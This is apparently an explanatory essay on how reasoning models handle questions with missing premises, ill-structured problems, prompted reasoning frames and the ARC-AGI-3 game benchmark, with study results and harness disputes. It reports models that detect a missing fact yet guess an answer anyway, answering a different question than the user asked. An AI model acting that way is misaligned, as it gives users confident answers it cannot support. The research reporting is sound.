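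Questions with a missing premise test something slightly different. The needed fact is absent from the question and from common knowledge, so the model has to recognise that the frame is incomplete and say so. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such a question as one that has exactly one valid answer with the premise and does not without it. A question might ask how far a runner goes each week, for example, without giving the length of a sprint. They removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and compared the models' responses with those to the complete versions:

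| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Said that information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models generated two to four times as much text when a number was missing from the problem, and most of them reported the missing number less often than GPT-4o, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace. When the prompt asked for the value of *a* and gave no other information, R1 generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

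In 95.5% of cases, R1's traces included some doubt that the problem could be solved, typically in about the second step. R1 acted on these doubts by refusing to answer at most about 17% of the time. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures this share separately because a model that never detects a gap needs a different remedy from one that detects it and guesses. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the guess as an answer to a different question from the one the user asked. This also fits the car wash question, where a model that answers "walk" has answered a question about how a person should travel 50 metres.

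In tests by Fan and colleagues, o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four sets of questions, including the hardest, where it recognised 30.8% of the gaps compared with GPT-4o's 15.4%. A model can therefore reason at length and still recognise a gap. Fan and colleagues take their results as a sign that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but the failures are more likely to come from how developers trained particular models.

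A plausible reason is that models are usually rewarded in training for correct answers, so they gain nothing by saying that a question has no answer but sometimes gain by guessing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, tested the effect of such training on three open models, two of them reasoning models from the Qwen3 family. Their missing-premise test gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for answering with a variable in its place, and less still for declining to answer. It penalises invented facts, especially when the model doesn't say that it invented them.

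| Model and training | Missing-premise score | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 37.1% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 8.7 | 64.6% |
| Also trained on incomplete questions | 51.7 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, before reinforcement learning | 29.2 | 43.3% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 5.3 | 69.2% |
| Also trained on incomplete questions | 57.2 | 69.6% |

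Training on answers alone made the two Qwen3 models much better at competition mathematics and much worse at handling gaps. When about 30% of the training questions had a gap, the models learned to handle gaps and kept nearly all of their AIME gains. The third model, Llama 3.1-8B, handled gaps badly from the start. Its missing-premise score rose only from 3.3 to 6.2 with training on answers alone, but reached 53.6 when the training included incomplete questions. Part of the improvement reflects the scoring, since Tong and colleagues used the same categories for the reward and the test. The damage from training on answers alone also depends on the measure. On two other sets of unanswerable questions, this training slightly increased how often Qwen3-8B simply declined to answer. Still, a fairly modest change in the training data had a large effect, which would be strange if reasoning models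 could not, in principle, see that a problem is incomplete.

Fan and colleagues suspected that part of the problem came from training that did too little to limit response length. When they fine-tuned a small non-reasoning model on just 50 of R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, it wrote more and recognised missing information less often. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that rewarding shorter reasoning makes models better at declining to answer underspecified questions.

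Noticing that information is missing is only the first step towards getting it. The bakery manager's questions were useful because the owner answered them. In all these tests, however, the conversation ends with the model's reply, so a model that asks for the length of a sprint never gets an answer to work with.

### People make similar errors

People sometimes get the car wash question wrong, though it spread as an example of something no person would. Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer it online with two buttons and no further context, and 28.5% chose walking. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten tries, about as often as the people surveyed.

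In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked at such errors more systematically. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, somebody turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many people chose "warmer". Across all scenarios, people were right 71% of the time.

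Details that should make no difference had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Carelessness explains little of this, because a second group of 70 people who saw some of the questions they had got wrong again tended to repeat their errors and even defended them. One reason may be that readers expect a stove mentioned in a story to matter. If so, the mistake resembles the one Li and colleagues found in all ten models, which acted on conditions that did not apply.

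The language models did poorly on much the same scenarios as people. The accuracy of gemma-4-12b, the model that most resembled people, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across kinds of question. Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Disabling heads that responded to particular objects, such as a painting rather than a mountain, made the model much less like people. Disabling heads that responded to abstract relations, such as north rather than south, had a smaller effect. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both models and people. The experiment shows this directly only for the models, since researchers can't disable parts of a human brain in the same way.

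This weakens the common argument that a model misled by an irrelevant detail is not really reasoning, because the same argument would apply to most people. It doesn't excuse the errors, and the stronger models made fewer of them. DeepSeek R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average. Yet GPT-5.2 had failed the car wash question ten times out of ten, so a model that does well on everyday scenarios on average can still fail a particular one repeatedly.

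Studdiford and Lupyan add that a person who gives a wrong answer can reconsider and see that it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on the car wash question, but only after a follow-up question that all but gave away the answer. Jo acknowledges that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test of whether the model could find the mistake on its own.

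## Ill-structured problems in human and model reasoning

The car wash question leaves out one fact, whereas a question such as how a country should pay for healthcare also leaves open what a reform should achieve, which facts are relevant and how to recognise a good answer. Simon thought that much of the work on such problems goes into structuring them. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* looks for this structuring in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

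Their study has two versions. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describe the first, which had only 54 human traces. The current version has different numbers, and some of them reverse the earlier findings.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li and colleagues took 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and illustrated them with a child building a LEGO spaceship:

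| Group | Elements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants (4) | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing | Not believing both that the ship is stable and that it will collapse |
| Meta-cognitive controls (5) | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation | Giving up on the wheels in order to finish the rest |
| Representations (7) | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation | Dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit |
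| Operations (12) | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking | Testing whether two pieces connect |

Verification checks a single step, while evaluation asks whether the whole approach is working. Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards a conclusion.

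The list is much wider than the four habits that helped small models learn Countdown, and some of its elements correspond to parts of a frame. Goal management concerns the goal, and selective attention picks out the facts that matter. Representational restructuring replaces one formulation of a problem with another.

### From traces to graphs

Li and colleagues collected answers from 16 text models to about 10,600 questions. Another model sorted the questions by a typology from the education researcher David Jonassen. Its well-structured types include algebra and story problems. Decision-making, troubleshooting, and diagnosis with a recommended treatment are in the middle. The ill-structured types are case analysis, design, and dilemmas (problems where no solution satisfies every side). Only 539 of the text questions were ill-structured, and the sound and image tasks added 18 more.

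A language model then marked the stretch of each trace where an element appeared, and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Li and colleagues turned the marked stretches into a graph. If a stretch of selective attention comes before a stretch of forward chaining, for example, an arrow leads from the first to the second. Other links show that two elements occur together or that one contains the other.

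To measure how strongly an element is associated with correct answers, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(element and correct) / (p(element) × p(correct))] / −ln p(element and correct)

A score of 0 means the element and correctness are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. Suppose that of 100 traces, 50 are correct, 40 contain selective attention, and 30 of those 40 are correct. The score is then ln(0.30 / 0.20) / −ln 0.30, or about 0.34.

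For each type of problem, Li and colleagues then built two sequences of up to seven elements. The typical sequence starts with the element that most often comes first, then follows the most frequent links. The successful sequence starts with the element that has the highest NPMI among those that open correct traces, then follows the links with the highest NPMI. Both sequences are composites, so no single trace necessarily follows either one in full.

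These results depend on the model's labels. Li and colleagues refined the instructions over several rounds, with two people reviewing the labels, but elements such as "conceptual processing" are hard to identify. When two people and GPT-4.1 looked for the same 28 elements in research papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.593 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random errors would mostly obscure differences between problem types. It would be worse if the model labelled checks in tidy written prose but missed them in rambling speech, because this would create a false difference between models and people.

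### How behaviour changes as problems lose structure

All but three of the text models regularly used at least 25 of the 28 elements. The exceptions were two models with 1.5 billion parameters and DeepHermes-3, which used only eight. The order of the elements by frequency was also nearly the same across models. So most of the models have the elements needed to reason about an ill-structured problem, or at least write text that looks as if they do.

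To compare models with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new problems: ten story problems, ten diagnosis problems and ten case analyses. They recruited 240 people online, who solved about six problems each while thinking aloud. Fifteen models answered the same problems. This part included no design problems or dilemmas, so the study does not show how people's reasoning changes on those.

The table gives the change in an element's average score between story problems and case analysis:

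| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Selective attention | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Representational restructuring | +0.46 | +0.48 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |

The models monitored themselves much less when the problem had no clear answer. People monitored themselves about as much as they did on problems with clear answers, and paid slightly more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor themselves more as uncertainty increases, while models' monitoring depends on whether an answer can be verified. One would expect this of models trained on questions with checkable answers, though the study did not test the cause.

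Other figures are more favorable to the models. Models restated the problem in a new way more often on case analysis, and the increase was as large as in people. In the current figures, forward chaining also becomes less common on case analysis, almost as much in models as in people, whereas The Decoder reported that linear, step-by-step processing takes over when tasks get messy.

The human traces are not a standard of good reasoning either, since only 507 of the 1,343 that received a clear grade (38%) were correct. The share of content devoted to self-awareness was also 4.5 percentage points lower in correct human traces than in incorrect ones, probably because people talk about what they don't know when they are stuck. In models, self-awareness was more common in correct traces, so making them monitor themselves exactly as people do might not help.

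Speech and writing differ in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning. A person may check a step silently, while a reasoning model usually has to write something down to use it later. The model traces were also longer, with a median of 475 words compared with 326 for the human transcripts, and longer traces contain more elements. Li and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the number of words in the trace, so a score of 2 in a 4,000-word trace becomes about 1.4. This removes much of the effect of length but doesn't account for thoughts people left unspoken. Because people leave things unsaid on both kinds of problem, the changes between them in the table are more reliable than a direct comparison of how much each group monitored itself.

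### Solving before representing the problem

In successful traces on algorithmic and diagnosis problems, models first picked out the relevant features and constraints, and then built a solution. Typical traces began with forward chaining, which was the most common first element in both algorithmic traces (36%) and diagnosis traces (45%). After that, the typical and successful sequences were similar. Li and colleagues compare the difference in first steps to an old finding that experts first represent a physics problem by its underlying principles, while novices work from its surface features.

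This is the study's most direct evidence about framing, and it partly supports the critics. But the pattern is weaker on the ten case analysis problems, where one would expect it to be strongest. The typical model sequence on these problems opened with logical coherence, sequential organisation and selective attention together, and did not include forward chaining. People's typical sequence also opened with logical coherence and selective attention.

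Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found the same haste with a different method. They told three reasoning models to translate scheduling problems and logic puzzles into a program and leave the solving to it. The models did some of the solving anyway in 85% of the traces, and this took up 24% of their reasoning tokens. The labels in this study are more trustworthy than those for 28 elements, because the labelling model only had to decide whether the reasoning model was solving the problem in a given paragraph, and it agreed with a person on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

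Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving by only about a quarter. When Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in the problem with placeholders, so that there was nothing to solve, 97% of the solving disappeared and the programs were just as accurate. The models could therefore represent a problem without solving it, but usually didn't. The solving did little harm, however, since traces with more of it were about as likely to end in a correct program as traces with less on the same problem. These problems were fully stated, so starting to solve them early couldn't commit a model to the wrong goal, as it could in the bakery example.

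A step that seems to be missing from a trace may also have happened inside the model. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model's internal activity while it worked on block puzzles with disguised action names. As the trace went on, the model's representations of the actions became more abstract and depended less on the misleading names. A model that writes its first deduction straight away may already have represented part of the problem internally, which labels on the trace's text would not show.

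### Telling a model which steps to follow

If successful traces follow a different order from typical ones, a model might do better when told to follow the successful order. Li and colleagues converted the successful sequence for each type of problem into a list and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions. The instructions for dilemmas ran to 1,215 words and had three phases:

1. Pick out the values, constraints, people and consequences that create the dilemma. This includes identifying what cannot all be satisfied at once, and separating considerations that could change the choice from details that are merely emotionally striking.
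2. Build a structured account of the dilemma from these parts, while generating several possible responses, putting dependent decisions in order and choosing a way to resolve the conflict.
3. Examine the decisive details closely while checking that the whole answer remains consistent.

They tested 15 open models on 50 problems of each type, half of which the model had originally answered correctly. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

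| Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Case analysis | Design | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +8.4 | +2.0 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +3.6 | −3.6 | +8.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +5.6 | −6.4 | +3.2 |

The gains of up to 60% reported in the press come from the paper's first version, which measured gains relative to the starting score. Half the sample was correct at the start, so a 60% gain is about 30 percentage points. The first version also left out design problems, because every model's accuracy on them fell to zero under guidance.

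Li and colleagues attribute weaker models' losses to the difficulty of following a long plan while solving a problem. DeepHermes-3 does not fit this explanation well. It was the least accurate model overall, and with guidance it lost 22.7 points on well-structured problems but gained 21.3 on ill-structured ones, more than any other model.

The strongest models gained on ill-structured problems, but they also gained 5.9 points on well-structured problems, which already had a complete frame. The gain on ill-structured problems was 3.8 points larger, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain on ill-structured problems came from dilemmas. On design, Simon's own example of an ill-structured problem, the models gained 2.0 points, which was less than the standard error of that gain.

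Dilemmas are also the hardest problems to grade. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference answer, and in the study's procedure an open-ended answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good. The text models' answers were marked right on 69.8% of dilemmas and 61.7% of algorithmic problems, but this difference is unlikely to mean that dilemmas are easier. In the study's first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers for questions without a checkable answer. If it also did so in the current version, the same model supplied both the instructions and the reference answers. Instructions to name the people affected and weigh the trade-offs would then tend to make an answer resemble the reference, whether or not they improved its judgement.

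The study compared guidance only with no guidance, so the gain could come from the order of the steps, the advice under each step or simply being told to be thorough. A prompt of the same length with the same steps in a different order would have shown whether the order mattered.

### Unused ability or supplied frame

Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have the elements that predict success but do not use them spontaneously. One point in favour of this reading is that the guidance was the same for every dilemma, so the model still had to find the conflict, the people affected and the decisive facts itself.

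A critic can reply that the instructions supplied much of the framing. They told the model it was facing a dilemma, what sort of facts to look for and what a good resolution looks like. Working out this guidance took thousands of graded traces, which no model has when it meets a new problem. The DeepHermes-3 result also fits poorly with the first reading, because that model gained the most on ill-structured problems and had shown the fewest elements beforehand.

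Another experiment helps distinguish having an ability from knowing when to use it. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite mathematics, logic and programming problems without changing their meaning or seeing the answers. One kind of rewrite spelled out subgoals, another recast the task as a different kind of reasoning, and a third removed the story. Eight models solved 56.0% of the original problems on average. The average rises to 83.6% if a problem counts as solved when the original or any of its rewrites led to a correct answer.

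Extra attempts explain only part of this gain. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems in one attempt and 54.8% in at least one of six. It solved 60.3% when given the original and five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% when given the original and the structured rewrites. The models could evidently solve many problems that they failed in the original wording, and a language model had written the versions they solved.

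Choosing the right rewrite was harder. On new problems, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4o decide when and how to rewrite. Accuracy on the problems it chose to rewrite fell by 5.6 points. When they also gave it a table showing which rewrites had helped with which types of problem, accuracy on the problems it chose rose by 11.0 points. Weaker models tended to gain the most, the reverse of what happened with guidance overall. This pattern supports Li and colleagues' explanation of the losses, since the solver here received a finished restatement and had no plan to carry out.

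The two experiments favour an intermediate reading, that language models can do much of the work of representing a problem once told what kind of representation it needs, but are poor at choosing the kind. On this reading, the supplied-frame claim is partly right about these models, though they lacked a general procedure, not the facts of the case, which they could find themselves. One could test this by giving a model the guidance for all eleven types and letting it choose. If it chose well and improved as much as when the guidance was chosen for it, the critic's reply would be much weaker.

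This evidence does not cover today's leading models, because both Li and colleagues and Amonkar and colleagues needed complete reasoning traces, which the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not release. The studies also posed each problem in a single prompt, so the models could not ask what the questioner wanted or look for facts missing from the prompt.

### Writing out the problem first

A simpler method uses the same instructions for every problem. Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, prompt a model to list the relevant entities, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints. They tell it not to propose a solution yet. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only what is on the list. Unlike the guidance for dilemmas, this method doesn't require graded traces or someone to classify the problem first.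 Jo's four steps for the car wash similarly made the model describe the task before answering.

Kumar and Rana compared their method with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions and observations, on tasks such as scheduling medication, planning routes and allocating resources. They rated constraint violations as "medium" for step-by-step prompting, "medium-low" for ReAct and "low" for their own method, and unstated assumptions as "frequent", "occasional" and "rare". But these were their own ratings of selected examples, and they reported no success rates. They conclude that many planning failures come from poor representation rather than poor reasoning, which is plausible but needs much better evidence. Li and colleagues' experiment is a much stronger test, despite its doubtful grading, because it reports changes in accuracy for 15 models.

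The method also covers only part of a frame, because the first prompt has the model list facts and actions but not the goal or what would count as success. In the bakery example, a model could list the owner, the staff, the prices and the opening hours without clarifying what "sales" meant. The second prompt makes omissions harder to repair, because a model told to use only its first list would have to leave out the bus stop even if it identified it later.

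## ARC-AGI-3 games with no stated rules or goal

Games let a model discover what it hasn't been told by trying things and seeing what happens, which it can't do when a study poses the whole problem in one prompt. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games with no stated rules or goal. The foundation had checked that people could solve every game without preparation. The best model initially scored 0.5%. By December one model had scored 100%, and people were arguing about how much of that score was due to the software around it.

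### What the player sees

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and the selection of any one cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The keys do different things in different games, and the player has to find out what they do. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions give no advantage. A model receives the grid as text, along with the number of the level it has reached. Its prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for submitting a move, but nothing else about the game.

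The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on ideas they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, and that some things move with a purpose. They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games. They considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

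The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. A player can solve some first levels by luck, but the designers intended that pressing keys at random would solve any other level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition with cash prizes. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so public and hidden scores are not comparable.

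### How the score compares a player with people

The foundation had ten members of the public try each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. They got no instructions and one attempt per game, and earned $5 for each game they solved on top of a fixed fee. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

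For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by the number of actions they had used, and took the one in the middle as the human baseline, or the one just behind the middle if the number was even. With four or five finishers, the baseline is the third best. If the baseline is *h* actions and a model takes *a* actions, then

level score = [min(1.15, *h* / *a*)]²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing the other levels. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, which lowers the model's score only slightly.

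A game's score is an average of its level scores weighted by level number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. A further cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Because the ratio is squared, exhaustive trial and error earns almost no credit, which makes the score useful for judging whether a model has understood a game. But a middling score doesn't show whether a model fails to find the goal or finds it slowly. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, and so would a model that played 63% of the games perfectly and got nowhere in the rest.

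The baseline is also more demanding than average human performance because it excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From first action to inferred goal

The public game cd82 contains a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. A player who tries the actions finds that the third turns the container and the fifth dips it in paint, but neither effect alone reveals a goal. The player then has to work out that the container's direction determines which side takes the paint, so turning and dipping together can produce a chosen pattern. This suggests that the picture in the corner might be a target to copy. The player can test this guess by turning the container to match the picture before dipping it. The game then moves to the next level, which confirms the guess.

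The bakery manager started with a vague goal and looked for relevant facts and actions. In cd82, the player starts with actions and can guess the goal only after using them to learn which facts matter.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of 160 replays from spring 2026, found that the models most often failed by learning what individual actions did without combining what they had learned. In one replay, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 what the third action did and by step 6 what the fifth did, but it never combined the two and scored zero. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

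The models also often mistook a game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. It treated ls20, where the player has to combine keys, as Breakout. Across the replays, models also mistook games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. One would expect such errors from a model that relies on ready-made ways of framing a problem.

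Success could also mislead the models. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. Its problem was often choosing between interpretations of the game, and having more ideas would not have fixed that.

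### Results from March to December

The table shows scores on the hidden games used to test commercial models. The standard harness lets a model carry its own notes from move to move. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and shortens the history when it gets long.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
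| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Scores at launch were close to zero. If every game had six levels, a model could average 0.5% by matching the baseline on the first level of one game in ten and completing no other levels. Opus 4.6 and competing models had a complete list of actions and could experiment freely, but they almost never worked out what they were supposed to do in a game.

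In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed low scores partly to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol began to lose its record of what it had tried.

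OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Even with better memory, Sol remained below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

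GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must come from runs with the adapter, because a model that used so few actions on nearly every level would score far above 62.7%.

Astra's low number of actions is better evidence of understanding than its score alone. A program can win some levels without any idea of the goal. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and explored as many of them as it could, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. But a player who wins by chance usually needs many more actions than one who knows the goal. Astra is unlikely to have used fewer actions than the median person on level after level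 without inferring the goals.

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for the technology site Paktechstan on results the foundation published on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness.

The competition has its own hidden games, and its entries must run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the largest models. Tufa Labs, a research company, came first with 72.56%, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. In June, Tufa Labs had led with a program that let a small open model play by writing and running code. According to ARC Prize, the team noted then that hand-designed tools made the model play worse. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open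 model compressed to fit on one graphics card. The entry's agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions, and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files.

These entries make it unlikely that success depends on an undisclosed feature of one company's model. They also show that a fairly small model can make substantial progress when given a good way to keep track of what it has learned.

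### How Astra kept track of a game

ARC Prize was struck by how Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to record the current state and plan its next moves. In a game called s5i5, for example, it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which gives the level, the direction a central hub faces, and the lengths of some moving parts. It also noted which control performed each operation.

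The grid has 4,096 cells, and a player who tried to reason about all of them would run out of time, like Dennett's robots. Astra's note contains only a direction and a few lengths. Nobody had told Astra that the game had a hub, that the lengths mattered, or that most of the coloured cells were irrelevant. It picked out the relevant facts itself, and its next moves were efficient enough to confirm that it had chosen well.

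Earlier evidence gave good reason to doubt that reasoning traces show how a model reaches its answer. Notes like these are more trustworthy evidence in the standard harness, because they are the only part of a model's thinking that carries over to the next move, and a model with bad notes would have to start again every time.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world built from symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra's use of such models "extraordinarily vindicating". He added that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works. The Dreyfus brothers had expected networks that learn from examples to succeed where symbolic programs failed. Astra is such a network, but it also writes its own symbols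 when it needs them.

### Memory or part of the frame

Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, led to a dispute about which one describes the model. OpenAI reported 99.9% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and declared the benchmark saturated. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) objected that many reports, including her own outlet's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

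The part of the dispute that matters here is what the adapter adds. If it contained hints about the games, somebody had already formulated part of the problem, and Astra's score would be little evidence of the model's own ability.

The foundation had good reasons to be suspicious of special harnesses. It wanted to test models the way it tested people, without instructions beforehand. It also released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show that a high score doesn't require intelligence. In another test, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at just three public games. With one of these, from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither TR87 nor BP35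 was among the three games, so the example supports a weaker conclusion, that the harness evidently helped with some unfamiliar games and not with others.

OpenAI argues that the standard harness stops the model from remembering what it was thinking a moment earlier, as every human player can. Before each action, the model has to reconstruct the game from a list of moves and a few notes. The players in San Francisco didn't have to do this, so comparing the model's action counts with theirs is fairer when the model can remember too.

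It helps to separate the harnesses by what they contain before a game begins:

| Harness | What it adds | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model's own notes | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% |
| Provider adapter | The model's earlier reasoning and a compacted history | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% |
| Schema | A method for working out a game | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5: 99.0% on public games |
| Recorded human play | The solution | 100% on public games |

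*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a harness that has the model decide what the objects and variables are, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The team ran Opus 4.8 first, used the stronger Fable 5 to replay the games on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better result. Schema contains no facts about any particular game, but it tells the model how to frame one, much like the written guidance that helped strong models with dilemmas. Someone who thinks models can handle only problems already formulated for them could fairly count this as help with the formulation.

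The adapter, by contrast, holds nothing about the game until the model has played, and afterwards it holds only the model's observations, actions and reasoning. The model still has to work out the goal, which facts are relevant and what the keys do. Compacting this history involves some framing, because it requires choosing which facts matter, but the summary can only preserve discoveries the model has already made, such as what the picture in the corner is for.

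Constantin's best evidence for the harness is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. Astra had little private reasoning to preserve in that run, so most of the benefit presumably came from memory, in the form of either a better record of the game or thoughts that Astra wrote in its visible replies.

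The other effort settings point the same way:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Longer thinking helped Astra a great deal when it had to rebuild its understanding at every move, but made no consistent difference when it could remember. The gain without memory is evidence against the idea that models can backtrack only within a given problem. Longer thinking also reduced the cost of the standard run, from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum, because Astra needed fewer actions.

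Memory explains why one model gets two scores, but not why scores with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December. The models had become much better at working out what a game is about. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, which seems right, since a buyer who wants the work done will use the adapter, while a researcher comparing models may prefer the score without it.

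### What the games still supply

Compared with planning puzzles, whose prompts state every rule, ARC-AGI-3 withholds a great deal. It still supplies something towards each part of the frame:

| Part of the frame | Supplied | Left to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | That there is one, and that people can reach it | What it is |
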